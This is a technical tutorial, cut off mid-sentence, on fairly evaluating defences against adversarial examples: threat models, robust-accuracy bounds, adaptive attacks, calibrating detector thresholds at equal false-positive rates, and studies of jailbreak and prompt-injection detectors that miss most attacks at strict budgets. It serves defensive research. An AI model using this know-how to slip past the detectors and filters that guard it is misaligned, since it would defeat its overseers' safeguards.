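# How to evaluate adversarial defences fairly: equal cost on clean inputs, multi-step gradient attacks and score-query attacks

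## What an evaluation of a defence has to establish

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered, within stated limits, so that a machine-learning system makes an error on it. A defence is anything that developers add to the system, or do while training it, to prevent such errors. To evaluate a defence, researchers attack the defended system and count how often it still gives the right answer. These evaluations have been unreliable for more than a decade. Researchers publish a defence with a high score, and others then break it with a better attack.

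Most of the methods come from work on image classifiers, and so does the best-known example, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) published in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They took a photograph that GoogLeNet, an image-labelling neural network, classified as a panda with 57.7% confidence. They moved every pixel value up or down by 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. The two pictures look the same to a person, but GoogLeNet labelled the second one a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

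The small changes caused errors because of their direction. The researchers took that direction from the gradient, a list with one number per pixel that shows which way to change the pixel to increase the network's error. A linear classifier shows why this works. It multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. If the image has n pixels, the weights have average size m, and every pixel moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the total moves by ε × m × n. A 28 by 28 pixel image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels, so with ε = 0.25 the total moves by 196 × m, although no pixel moves by more than a quarter of its range. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear model to tell 3s from 7s, and it made errors on 1.6% of ordinary digits and 99% of digits altered in this way.

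### Kinds of defence

Robust training changes the model itself, usually through adversarial training, in which developers generate adversarial examples during training and teach the model to classify them correctly. In the 2014 experiments, this cut one network's error rate on altered digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. Later versions train against stronger attacks that take many small gradient steps. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) reports attacks on one of these versions using CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The attacks left the model with 47% accuracy and did not reduce it below the level originally claimed for the defence, which is rare in this literature.

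Input purification cleans the image before classification and leaves the classifier unchanged. The cleaning can be as simple as JPEG compression. PixelDefend is more elaborate and uses a generative model to replace each image with a nearby one that is more probable under the model. PixelDefend reported 46% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, which Athalye and colleagues reduced to 9%.

Randomisation makes the computation unpredictable. One defence rescales each image to a random size and pads it with a border of random width before classifying it, and another switches off randomly chosen parts of the network. Detection with rejection uses a second model or a statistical test to flag suspicious inputs, which the system refuses instead of trying to classify them correctly. False alarms cause the system to refuse some legitimate inputs from ordinary users too.

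Adversarial training has held up best of these. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), it is still robust in tests, but it is hard to scale to large models, is weak against kinds of change that the training did not cover, and reduces accuracy on clean inputs.

### The threat model

The threat model defines which altered inputs count as successful attacks. It states what the attacker wants, knows and may change, and what resources the attacker may use. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), organises the field partly by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) ask every defence paper to state the same three. They add that without such a statement, the paper's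 claim is either impossible to refute or easy for anyone to refute.

An evaluation first has to establish the attacker's goal. An untargeted attacker wants any wrong answer, while a targeted attacker wants a particular one. The untargeted goal is easier to reach, so withstanding untargeted attacks is the harder test for a defence. In some domains only one kind of error matters. For example, a malware author wants the detector to classify a malicious program as harmless, and gains nothing if it flags a harmless program as malicious.

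An evaluation also has to specify the limit on changes to the input, which for images is usually a norm and a perturbation budget ε. The norm defines how the size of a change is measured, and ε is the largest size allowed. The ℓ∞ norm measures the largest change to any pixel, the ℓ2 norm measures Euclidean distance, and ℓ0 counts the pixels that differ. A common budget is ε = 0.031 in ℓ∞ on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 8 of 256 brightness levels. Carlini and colleagues concede that such limits fit real threats poorly, since a real attacker may have no reason to keep changes small. They argue that the limits are still useful because a system that fails under tiny changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones too. This argument is persuasive for photographs but applies less easily to malware, where the altered program has to keep working and closeness to the original hardly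 matters.

An evaluation should treat limits on queries and limits on computation separately. The operator of an online service can restrict how many inputs a stranger submits, so a query limit may be realistic. But the operator cannot restrict how much computation attackers run on their own computers. Athalye and colleagues therefore reject artificial caps on computation, such as a limit of a few thousand attack steps. They argue that a defence that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes one second.

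Knowledge includes the kind of access that the attacker has to the model, and three levels cover most cases:

- With gradients (white-box access), the attacker has the weights and can compute how the output responds to every pixel.
- With scores, the attacker submits inputs and reads the numerical confidences that come back. By trying small changes the attacker can estimate a useful direction without ever seeing the weights.
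- With the final output only, the attacker sees a label, or learns that the system accepted or refused the input. The search then has to feel its way along the boundary where the answer flips, and this takes many more queries.

Each level includes the one below it, because anyone who has the weights can compute the scores, and anyone who sees the scores can tell which label is on top. Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024) formalise this ordering in *SoK*. They add a count of remaining queries to the second and third levels, and say that most papers describe the attacker's knowledge too loosely for anyone to compare results.

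Athalye and colleagues give a good example of a testable claim: 90% accuracy against ℓ∞ changes of at most 0.031, with full white-box access for the attacker. The claim must hold for every attack within its terms, and only such an attack can refute it. If the claim is robustness to ℓ2 changes of up to 1.5, an attacker who succeeds under another norm has learned something useful about the system but has not refuted the claim.

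### Why a failed attack proves little

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the system handles correctly whatever the attacker does within the threat model. For a classifier f and n test inputs x₁, …, xₙ with true labels y₁, …, yₙ, it is

$$\mathrm{RA}(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\min_{x':\,\|x'-x_i\|\le\varepsilon}\;\mathbf{1}\big[f(x')=y_i\big]$$

The last term equals 1 when the classifier gives the right label and 0 otherwise. The minimum runs over every altered input x′ within distance ε of the original, so one misclassified point in that region makes the minimum 0. The sum then averages over inputs, as ordinary accuracy does. A randomised defence may answer the same input differently each time, so the evaluator must also define what counts as an error. In some tests, Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of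 ten.

A few hundred or a thousand test inputs are enough to estimate the average. The minimum is harder to estimate because the region around each image holds far too many points to check one by one, and random sampling rarely hits the ones that cause errors. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure. An attack is a directed search for the minimum, but it may not find it.

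When an attack finds an allowed change that causes an error, the term for that input is certainly 0. When it finds none, a change it didn't try could still cause an error. Accuracy under attack can therefore be higher than the true robust accuracy but never lower. A certificate is a mathematical proof that no allowed change to a given input can alter the system's answer. The share of inputs with both a correct answer and a certificate can therefore be lower than the true robust accuracy but never higher. Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues, in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, describe certificates as giving a lower bound on robustness and attacks an upper bound. Suppose that a classifier labels 950 of 1,000 images correctly, that the best attack so far breaks 300 of those, and that certificates cover 200 of the remaining 650. Its robust accuracy is between 20% and 65%, but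 a reader who sees only the 65% may mistake that upper bound for the robust accuracy itself.

The random rescaling defence shows how loose an upper bound can be. In the original evaluation, the strongest attack left the classifier right on 32.8% of the images it had classified correctly before the attack. Athalye and colleagues tested the same defence with an attack that properly accounted for the random choices, and the figure dropped to 0.0%.

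Strong enough certificates would settle whether a defence works, but current ones are limited. They apply only to the specific inputs that someone has checked. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* notes that the certified distances are typically smaller than changes a person could notice, and Fenaux and Kerschbaum put the overhead of running provably robust models at several orders of magnitude. The evidence for most defences is therefore a list of failed attacks. An attack can fail because the defence works, but it can also fail because of a programming error, a badly chosen setting or gradient masking, in which the defence makes its gradients useless to the attacker without removing the adversarial examples. An attacker needs only one method that works, so the defender has to rule out all three of these other explanations.

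### How much the attacker should know

Security engineers assume that the attacker knows how a defence works. This is Kerckhoffs's principle, which dates from 1883 and underlies modern cryptography, where the encryption method is public and only the key is secret. Carlini and colleagues apply the principle to machine learning and set two conditions for anything a defender wants to keep secret. The defender must be able to replace it easily if it leaks, and an attacker must not be able to extract it by querying the system. Random numbers drawn afresh for each input meet both conditions, but a fixed random vector added to every output fails the second, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

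Assuming a well-informed attacker also saves work. Such an attacker can do anything a poorly informed one can, so a defence that is truly robust against the well-informed attacker is robust against both. Robustness against a poorly informed attacker does not guarantee robustness against a well-informed one.

Not everyone accepts that this describes the real world. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) cites a collaboration between industry and universities, by Apruzzese and colleagues, whose general view was that "Real attackers don't compute gradients." They could not identify a real attacker who had done so. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) takes the argument further for systems that watch network traffic for intruders. Outsiders cannot see the weights of such a system,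 it is not designed to answer their queries, and the features of network traffic constrain one another so tightly that many alterations are impossible. The paper concludes that defences against gradient attacks have large drawbacks and little benefit in this domain.

For a system like that, the objection may well be right about where to spend money, but it is a weaker argument about how to evaluate a defence. The absence of a known case is little evidence of what a determined attacker could do, and an attacker without gradients can still try other methods. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers one who repeatedly makes random changes to a file and keeps the most promising candidate.

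It is better to state and test robustness to an attacker with limited knowledge as a separate claim. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) shows how to do this for detectors. A zero-knowledge attacker does not know that a detector exists, so the evaluator attacks the classifier alone and checks whether the detector catches the resulting inputs. A perfect-knowledge attacker has the detector's parameters and attacks the classifier and detector together. A third attacker knows the type of detector and how its developers trained it, but does not have the trained detector. To simulate this attacker, the evaluator trains a substitute detector on separate data, attacks the substitute and tries the resulting inputs on the real system.

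The attacker's knowledge of the defence can greatly change the result. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tests purification on images of web-shop pages like those AI agents read. With JPEG compression as the defence, accuracy was 40.0% against an attacker who did not know about it and 8.3% against one who did. Both numbers are sound, but they measure robustness to different attackers. A developer who publishes the first should explain why attackers will not find out about the compression. Carlini and colleagues go further and see no justification for studying an attacker who is unaware of the defence, since surviving such an attacker is the bare minimum.

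### From static to adaptive tests, 2017 to 2020

Researchers took some years to accept this standard. Early defence papers mostly used static attacks, which were existing attacks not adapted to the defence under test. In 2017 Carlini and Wagner defeated ten detectors with attacks aimed at each one. A year later Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018 and found that seven relied on gradient masking. They broke six of those seven fully and the other in part.

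This criticism led more researchers to test defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed for a finished defence by someone who knows how it works. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) estimate that the share of defences tested this way rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then circumvented thirteen recent defences, almost all of which had already been tested with adaptive attacks. They chose the thirteen to illustrate different ideas, so the result can't be read as a failure rate for the field, but it does show that a paper's use of an adaptive attack is little guarantee that the defence works.

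The same problem has since appeared in neighbouring fields. Mujkanovic and colleagues surveyed 49 defences for graph neural networks, found virtually no adaptive testing, and showed that most of the seven they attacked were barely better than no defence. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) finds the same fault in research on attacks that reconstruct a model's training data. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) calls adaptive attacks by attackers with only query access largely underexplored.

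### Two conditions for comparing defences

To rank two defences fairly, an evaluator must first ensure that they do equal harm on clean inputs, measured in false alarms, refusals and lost accuracy. Otherwise, a useless detector that rejects every input could rank first because it catches every attack. When Carlini and Wagner tested two early detectors on CIFAR-10, the detectors caught 70% of the attacks but also wrongly flagged 40% of ordinary images. Judged by detection rate alone, they might look better than a detector that caught 60% of attacks and wrongly flagged only 1% of ordinary images. Most detectors have an adjustable threshold, so an evaluator can usually set them to the same false-positive rate before attacking them.

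The second requirement is an equally serious attack on each defence. Two of the ICLR 2018 papers show why. One paper, on a variant of adversarial training, tested its model properly and reported about 16% accuracy at ε = 0.015. The other, which combined adversarial training with a special encoding of pixel values, used a weaker attack and reported 80% at twice that perturbation budget. Athalye and colleagues could not lower the first figure by much, but they cut the second to 30%, which is worse than adversarial training achieves without the encoding. Ranking the defences by their published accuracy would therefore have favoured the one that was tested less rigorously.

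Evaluators should use the same threat model for every defence and try equally hard to break each one, but they should adapt the attack to the defence. Running the same attack code on every defence favours any that happens to disrupt that code. Equal working hours are also an inadequate measure of effort. Mujkanovic and colleagues needed about half an hour for a first working attack on one graph defence and three days for another, so an evaluator who stopped after a day would have called the second one robust.

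## Setting every defence to the same cost on clean inputs

Most detectors give each input a score, and the system refuses inputs that score above a threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also refuses more legitimate inputs, so the choice of threshold can determine which of two detectors looks better. In an invented example, detector A catches 70% of attacks and wrongly flags 10% of clean inputs, while detector B catches 55% and wrongly flags 1%. If the evaluator raises A's threshold until it also flags only 1% of clean inputs, A catches 40% of attacks, 15 points fewer than B.

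Readers often can't make this correction themselves because the papers omit the defence's false-positive rate at the threshold meant for deployment. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026) surveys defences for systems that look up documents before answering, where an attacker may have planted text in the documents. Twelve of those defences had no published false-positive rate at that threshold.

### What to match

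Two defences have a matched clean burden when they cost ordinary users the same before anyone attacks them. The phrase is only a description, not an established technical term. To put a number on the burden, count a clean input as handled well only if the system accepts it and also classifies it correctly:

$$B = 1-\Pr(\text{accepted and correct}) = \mathrm{FPR}+\Pr(\text{accepted but wrong})$$

All of these probabilities are over clean inputs. A classifier without a detector accepts everything, so its burden is just its ordinary error rate.

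When several detectors protect the same classifier, matching their false-positive rates is usually enough, because the classifier makes the same mistakes in every system. When the defences use different classifiers, the evaluator should match B. If only false-positive rates were matched, an adversarially trained network could lose ten points of clean accuracy and still count as equal to a standard network, because neither refuses any inputs.

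In *A Few Large Shifts* (2025), a CIFAR-10 classifier labels 92.49% of clean images correctly on its own. With a detector attached and set to a 5% false-positive rate, the system gets 88.70% right, so the share of clean images mislabelled or refused rises from 7.51% to 11.30%. The increase is less than five points because the classifier would have mislabelled some of the refused images anyway. Two detectors with equal false-positive rates can therefore differ slightly in this share, even on the same classifier.

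B treats a refusal and a wrong label as equally bad, which is rarely true. A person who is refused can try again or complain, but a wrong label may go unnoticed. The two parts of B are therefore worth reporting separately, and false refusals by chatbots need their own measure. B also leaves out delay and computation. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (Li, Akil and Bertino, 2026) reports computation separately for defences of a Windows malware detector that its operators retrain every month. Retraining took 0.24 hours without a defence and 18.40 hours with the slowest one.

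Some benchmarks report only how much accuracy a defence loses, which depends on the baseline model. *TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026) gives an example from defences that remove backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker has trained into a model. On models with no backdoor, three such defences appeared to raise accuracy by 1.84 points on average. After the researchers changed one setting used to train those models, the same defences lowered it by 0.78 points. Reporting the clean accuracy of each complete system avoids this problem.

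### Choosing the budget

The evaluator next chooses a budget α, the share of clean inputs that each detector may flag. In security products, α has to be small. Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues (2024) explain in *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments* that false positives interfere with the normal work of a vendor's clients and usually require prompt investigation. They describe this as a hard constraint on which models a vendor can deploy.

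A rate of 1% sounds low, but it can be very costly when attacks are rare. Imagine a service that receives a million inputs a day, 100 of them attacks. A detector that catches 80% of attacks and flags 1% of clean inputs raises 80 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones. Only one alarm in 126 is real, and staff who investigate all of them will spend nearly all their time on legitimate users. If the detector could keep the same detection rate at a false-positive rate of 0.01%, there would be about 100 false alarms a day and 44% of all alarms would be real. In general, if a share π of inputs are attacks, the share of alarms that are real is

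$$\frac{\pi\cdot\mathrm{TPR}}{\pi\cdot\mathrm{TPR}+(1-\pi)\cdot\mathrm{FPR}}$$

This share is the detector's precision. Matching detectors on precision directly is difficult because precision depends on π, which operators rarely know and which changes whenever attackers become more active. Berlin (2026), in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, points out that the denominator of the false-positive rate is the number of benign inputs, which is large and easy to establish, while the denominator of precision is the number of alarms, which is much smaller and less certain. It is better to use a rough guess about π when choosing α, and then match the detectors on false-positive rate.

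People will disagree about the right α, so it helps to report results for several values. Li and colleagues use 0.5%, 1% and 2%, which they describe as typical for malware detectors.

### Setting the threshold and freezing it

Once α is fixed, the procedure is short:

1. Collect clean inputs like those the system will receive in use, and divide them into a calibration set and a test set.
2. Score the calibration set with each detector, and place that detector's threshold at the (1 − α) quantile of its scores. For α = 1%, this is the score that only 1% of the calibration inputs exceed.
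3. Freeze the threshold, together with any reference data that the detector uses.
4. Count false alarms on the test set. This gives the realised false-positive rate, which belongs in the results next to α.
5. Attack the frozen system, and start the attack afresh for every other value of α.

The calibration uses no attack inputs. Developers don't know in advance what attacks on a deployed system will look like, and a threshold tuned on one attack may suit only that attack.

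The attack has to start again at each new threshold because many attacks stop as soon as they succeed. Li and colleagues use MalGuise, an attack that adds harmless instructions to a malicious program, reads the detector's score after each change, and stops when the score falls below the threshold. Suppose it stops just below the threshold for a 0.5% false-positive rate. The threshold for a 2% rate is lower, so the detector may well catch the same file there. An evaluator who reused the file would count this as robustness, although the attack might have got past the lower threshold if it had kept going.

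Li and colleagues define attack success in malware detection as the share of already detected malware that escapes detection after alteration. Even at equal false-positive rates, each defence detects a different set of files, so the attack success rates are measured on different malware. Li and colleagues therefore attacked only files that all nine of their models had detected. Every model is then tested on the same files, but these are the easiest to detect, and in one month there were only 54 of them at the 0.5% setting.

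An attack's success rate leaves out malware that gets past a defence unaltered. In the study, the defence with the highest cost on clean inputs reduced MalGuise's success rate to 3%, compared with 5% for a variant with a much lower cost. But its detection rate on unaltered malware was 32–44% lower than the undefended model's. Few operators would accept that to lower the attack's success rate by two points, so an evaluation needs to report the detection rate on unaltered malware alongside the attack results.

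### How many clean inputs are enough

Suppose a detector flags 2 of 200 clean test inputs. The estimated false-alarm rate is 1%, but the exact 95% interval from the binomial distribution (the Clopper–Pearson interval) runs from 0.1% to 3.6%. Its lower end is the true rate at which two or more false alarms would occur only 2.5% of the time, and its upper end is the rate at which two or fewer would be that rare. If the detector flags 100 of 10,000 inputs, the estimate is still 1%, but the interval narrows to 0.8% to 1.2%. With 200 inputs, two detectors could both appear to meet a 1% budget when one produces ten times as many false alarms as the other.

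Berlin gives a rule for planning the sample. To estimate a false-positive rate p to within a relative margin r, the evaluator needs about

$$n\approx\frac{4}{r^{2}p}$$

clean inputs. For p = 1% and a margin of a quarter either way, that is 6,400 inputs. For p = 0.1% it is 64,000. The rule comes from a normal approximation, so the exact interval is safer when there are only a few false alarms. In Berlin's own test on credit-card transactions, a threshold meant for 0.01% flagged 13 of 139,315 legitimate transactions, and the exact interval was 0.0050% to 0.0160%. Even with that many transactions, the upper end is about three times the lower end.

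The threshold is uncertain too, because it comes from a limited calibration set. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) describes a detector for altered images sent to models that read both pictures and text. Its threshold is the 98th percentile of the scores of 100 clean images. This ensures a false-positive rate of at most 2% only on those 100 images, although the paper claims it for clean images in general. With a threshold at the second-highest of 100 clean scores, the true false-positive rate would fall between 0.2% and 5.4% in 95% of repeated calibrations. The paper tests the detector on another 100 clean images, too few to show whether the true rate is near the top or the bottom of that range.

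Choosing a threshold by rank also introduces a small bias. A detector that flags scores at or above the k-th highest of n clean scores will on average flag a share k/(n + 1) of new clean inputs instead of k/n. This hardly matters in practice. For a 0.1% target and 50,000 clean inputs, Berlin's correction changes the rate by about 0.6% of its value, while the sampling error is about 28% with or without the correction.

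### When real users differ from the calibration set

A large calibration set doesn't help if its inputs are unlike the ones users send. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, tested this on detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a chatbot produce content it would normally refuse. They ran four detectors, each of which examines a language model's internal computation, on four small open models from 2023 and 2024 (Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Vicuna), using published jailbreaks from twelve families. The attackers did not adapt to the detectors, and attackers who did could lower the detection rates.

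The researchers set every threshold for a 5% false-positive rate on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. They then counted false alarms on 500 prompts written by real users, taken from the ToxicChat collection. One detector, MTK, compares a prompt with known harmless and known malicious examples at each layer of the language model. On Llama-2, it flagged 23.6% of the harmless ToxicChat prompts, nearly five times the 5% target.

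The Dolly threshold was too low mainly because Dolly prompts received lower scores than the prompts of real users. A sample of 200 prompts can also put a threshold in the wrong place by chance, but the researchers calculated that chance would seldom take the false-alarm rate above about 9%. When they calibrated MTK on equally small samples from ToxicChat, they got fewer false alarms. On WildChat, another collection of real conversations, the Dolly thresholds exceeded the 5% budget in 19 of 20 combinations of detector and language model. The detectors included a simple text filter that the researchers added for comparison.

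Tehabsim and colleagues then recalibrated on about 1,000 real-user prompts. On Llama-2, this lowered MTK's false-positive rate to 5.4%, but its average detection rate fell from 96.5% to 57.0%. Much of the original detection rate had therefore depended on flagging almost a quarter of legitimate prompts. The table gives their results for MTK, with detection averaged over the twelve families.

| Language model | FPR, threshold from curated prompts | FPR after recalibration | Attacks caught after recalibration (5% budget) | Attacks caught (1% budget) | AUROC |
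|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 23.6% | 5.4% | 57.0% | 12.5% | 0.935 |
| Llama-3 | 11.6% | 3.2% | 74.2% | 17.4% | 0.962 |
| Mistral | 27.2% | 4.8% | 60.8% | 16.0% | 0.943 |
| Vicuna | 25.2% | 4.2% | 55.4% | 36.9% | 0.912 |

A detector's reference data also needs to be frozen. When Tehabsim and colleagues replaced a quarter of MTK's malicious examples with ones resembling a particular family of jailbreaks, MTK's detection of that family on Llama-3 rose from 0.2% to 100%, while its average detection rate over the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. They also ran the released code with 50 different random seeds, which change the reference examples among other things. The seeds chosen by MTK's developers ranked first by average AUROC on three of the language models and second on the fourth. Tehabsim and colleagues draw no conclusion about how the developers chose those seeds,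 but results from a single set of reference examples may well make a detector look better than it is.

### Why a high AUROC is not enough

The last column of the table gives the AUROC, the area under the curve that plots detection rate against false-positive rate across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen clean input. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. Researchers like AUROC because it doesn't require choosing a threshold, but covering every threshold means it includes performance at false-positive rates of 30% or 60%, which are too high for practical use.

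Suppose every attack scores higher than 94% of clean inputs but lower than the remaining 6%. The detector then has a high AUROC of 0.94. But if it may flag only 5% of clean inputs, its threshold is above every attack's score, and it detects none of them.

Tehabsim and colleagues found almost exactly this pattern. On Llama-2, MTK had an AUROC of 0.942 against SAA, a family of jailbreaks that add an optimised string of text to a harmful request, but it caught only 11.4% of the prompts at a realised false-positive rate of 5.4%. When the researchers lowered the threshold, the false-positive rate rose to 7.6% and MTK caught all of them. On Llama-3, the AUROC was 0.918 and the detection rate was 0.2%. At the 5% false-positive budget, 11 of the 16 pairs of detector and language model had at least one sizeable attack family with an AUROC of 0.85 or more and a detection rate below 20%.

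The AUROC can even rank two detectors in the wrong order. The simple filter in the study measures perplexity, which is how improbable a text is under a language model. On Llama-2 its AUROC was 0.574, barely better than guessing, while MTK's was 0.935. Yet at a 1% budget the filter caught 17.1% of attacks on average, compared with 12.5% for MTK. The filter is nearly useless against fluent jailbreaks, but it caught more attacks overall at this strict budget because it detects strings of gibberish with almost no false alarms.

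The detection rate at a stated false-positive rate is the better main result, reported for each kind of attack because an average could hide large differences. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) tested three published detectors of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a language model will read. He set each detector's threshold once, for a 1% false-positive rate on ordinary prompts, and left it unchanged for other kinds of input. The detectors missed between 1% and 97% of attacks, depending on the detector and the kind of attack.

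### Baselines at the same budget

A detector also needs to beat very simple methods at the same α. One is random rejection, which refuses every input with probability α, whether it is clean or an attack. At α = 1%, it therefore catches 1% of attacks. Random rejection is easy to beat, but it is a useful check when α is large and the evaluator counts each refused attack as a success for the defence. At α = 10%, an undefended classifier with 0% robust accuracy would score 10% by refusing inputs at random.

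Random rejection is also a useful baseline on clean inputs. If the CIFAR-10 system in *A Few Large Shifts* refused 5% of clean images at random, it would accept and correctly label 0.95 × 92.49%, or 87.87%. With the actual detector, which also refused 5%, the figure was 88.70%, so only 3.79 of the five points of refusals fell on images that the classifier would have labelled correctly. The other 1.21 points, about 24% of the refusals, fell on images that it would have mislabelled, compared with about 7.5% for random refusals.

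A plain confidence threshold is a stronger baseline. The system refuses an input when the classifier's highest class probability is too low. The evaluator sets the cut-off so that the system refuses a share α of clean inputs, as for any other detector. This requires no extra model or training, so a new detector that can't do better adds nothing useful. The comparison is fair only if the evaluator puts as much effort into attacking the baseline as into attacking the new detector.

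### Defences without a threshold

An adversarially trained classifier's clean accuracy is fixed after training. If the defence it is compared with has an adjustable threshold, the evaluator can set that threshold so that both systems have the same burden on clean inputs, then attack both. Attacking the adjustable defence at several thresholds and plotting its robust accuracy against its burden gives more information. The fixed classifier is then a single point above or below the curve.

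If neither defence has a threshold, the evaluator can create intermediate settings by choosing at random, for each input, between two settings with burdens B₁ and B₂. If the first is used with probability λ, the combined burden is λB₁ + (1 − λ)B₂, so a suitable λ gives any burden between B₁ and B₂. One of the settings can be the undefended model. *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments* applies this idea to ordinary classifiers. It plots their true-positive rates against their false-positive rates and draws the outer boundary around the points. A classifier inside the boundary is never the best choice, however the two kinds of error are weighted, and a hybrid of two classifiers can reach the points between them.

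An attacker makes the accuracy of a mixture harder to predict than its burden. For an altered input x′, let a₁(x′) be 1 if setting 1 handles it correctly and 0 if not, and define a₂(x′) in the same way. If the attacker has one attempt and can't see which setting the system will choose, then

$$\min_{x'}\big[\lambda a_1(x')+(1-\lambda)a_2(x')\big]\;\ge\;\lambda\min_{x'}a_1(x')+(1-\lambda)\min_{x'}a_2(x')$$

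On the left, the attacker must send one input that works as well as possible against both settings. On the right, the attacker sees which setting was chosen and sends the best input against it. Knowing the choice can only help the attacker, so the mixture's worst-case accuracy is at least the average of the two settings' worst-case accuracies, weighted by λ and 1 − λ. It is higher than that average when some images have altered versions that fool each setting separately but none that fools both.

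Suppose, with invented numbers, that one setting has a burden of 4% and a robust accuracy of 30%, and another has 12% and 50%. To reach a burden of 10%, the system uses the second setting for three quarters of inputs and the first for the rest, and its robust accuracy is at least 0.75 × 50% + 0.25 × 30% = 45%. Another defence with a burden of 10% and a robust accuracy of 40% would be no improvement. The 45% bound assumes true worst-case accuracies, but attacks give only upper bounds on those, so the evaluator should attack the mixture itself as well as calculating the average.

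The guarantee also applies only to a single attempt. In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) consider an attacker who submits the same input repeatedly. If a randomised system handles an input correctly with probability p, it handles it correctly N times in a row with probability pᴺ. If an image fools only one of the two settings, an equal mixture withstands one attempt half of the time but ten attempts only 0.1% of the time. An attacker who keeps trying therefore needs only an image that fools either setting, so the mixture is at best as robust as the weaker one.

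Lucas and colleagues measured this effect on randomised smoothing, a defence that adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes a majority vote over the classifier's answers. The defence's accuracy fell as the number of attempts grew. A version that used the same noise every time kept its accuracy, because repeating a failed input could not change the answer. Mixing is therefore reasonable for comparing defences when an attacker gets one try, but it gives wrong results for an online service where an attacker can easily retry.

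### An early comparison at a fixed acceptance rate

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, were early in comparing defences at a fixed cost to clean inputs. Ordinary adversarial training pushes a network towards high confidence on altered images. Theirs teaches it to become less confident as the alteration grows, so that a plain confidence threshold can refuse the altered images. During training, the target for an image altered by δ is a blend of the correct label and an even spread over all K classes:

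$$\tilde y=\lambda\,y+(1-\lambda)\tfrac{1}{K},\qquad \lambda=\Big(1-\min\big(1,\tfrac{\|\delta\|_\infty}{\varepsilon}\big)\Big)^{10}$$

For an unaltered image, λ is 1 and the target is the correct label. At the full perturbation budget, λ is 0 and the network learns to give every class the same probability.

The researchers set each network's threshold so that it refused at most 1% of the clean images it classified correctly, using 1,000 images excluded from the other measurements. They call this a 99% true-positive rate because they treat clean images as the positives, whereas most work on detectors treats attacks that way. They did not report the AUROC because they considered refusing a large share of correctly classified clean images unacceptable. They also let networks with standard or adversarial training refuse inputs in the same way, which amounts to including the plain confidence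 baseline.

The networks had equal refusal rates but unequal burdens, because their clean accuracies differed. Assuming every network refuses the full 1%, its burden B follows from its published clean error. The table lists B alongside the robust error, which is the error rate under attack among images the attacker can get the system to accept. SVHN consists of photographs of house numbers, and the attacks change each pixel by up to 0.03. The adversarial training shown used half clean and half altered images. TRADES is another form of adversarial training, which the researchers did not test on SVHN.

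| Training method | SVHN: burden | SVHN: robust error | CIFAR-10: burden | CIFAR-10: robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4.6% | 99.9% | 9.2% | 100.0% |
| Adversarial training | 4.4% | 56.0% | 17.4% | 62.7% |
| Confidence-calibrated | 3.9% | 39.1% | 11.0% | 68.4% |
| TRADES | – | – | 16.0% | 43.5% |

On SVHN, the confidence-calibrated network has both the lowest burden on clean inputs and the lowest robust error, so no adjustment for burden could reverse the order. The refusal option alone can't explain this advantage, because the standard network had the same option and failed on 99.9% of images.

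On CIFAR-10, the ranking depends on how much burden is allowed. TRADES has a much lower robust error than the confidence-calibrated network, but its burden is five percentage points higher. Stutz and colleagues tried refusing up to 5% of correctly classified images, which would raise their network's burden to about 14.6%, and found that robustness improved only slightly. TRADES therefore looks better if a burden of about 16% is allowed, although its network was also roughly ten times as large.

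An operator could bring TRADES down to a burden of 11% by using it for about 26% of inputs and the standard network for the rest. The robust accuracy of that mixture would be about 15% if the attacker can find images that fool both networks, which is likely because the standard network is so easy to fool. The confidence-calibrated network is the better choice at this burden because its robust accuracy is about 32%.

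## Running multi-step gradient attacks

Once every defence reduces performance on clean inputs by the same amount, the evaluator can start attacking. An attacker with white-box access can compute the loss, a number that grows as the classifier becomes more wrong about an input, and the gradient of that loss with respect to each pixel. A gradient attack uses this gradient to search the allowed region for an input with a high loss.

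The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues used to turn the panda into a gibbon, makes this search in one step. For a clean input x with true label y, a loss L and a budget ε in the maximum (ℓ∞) norm, the altered input is

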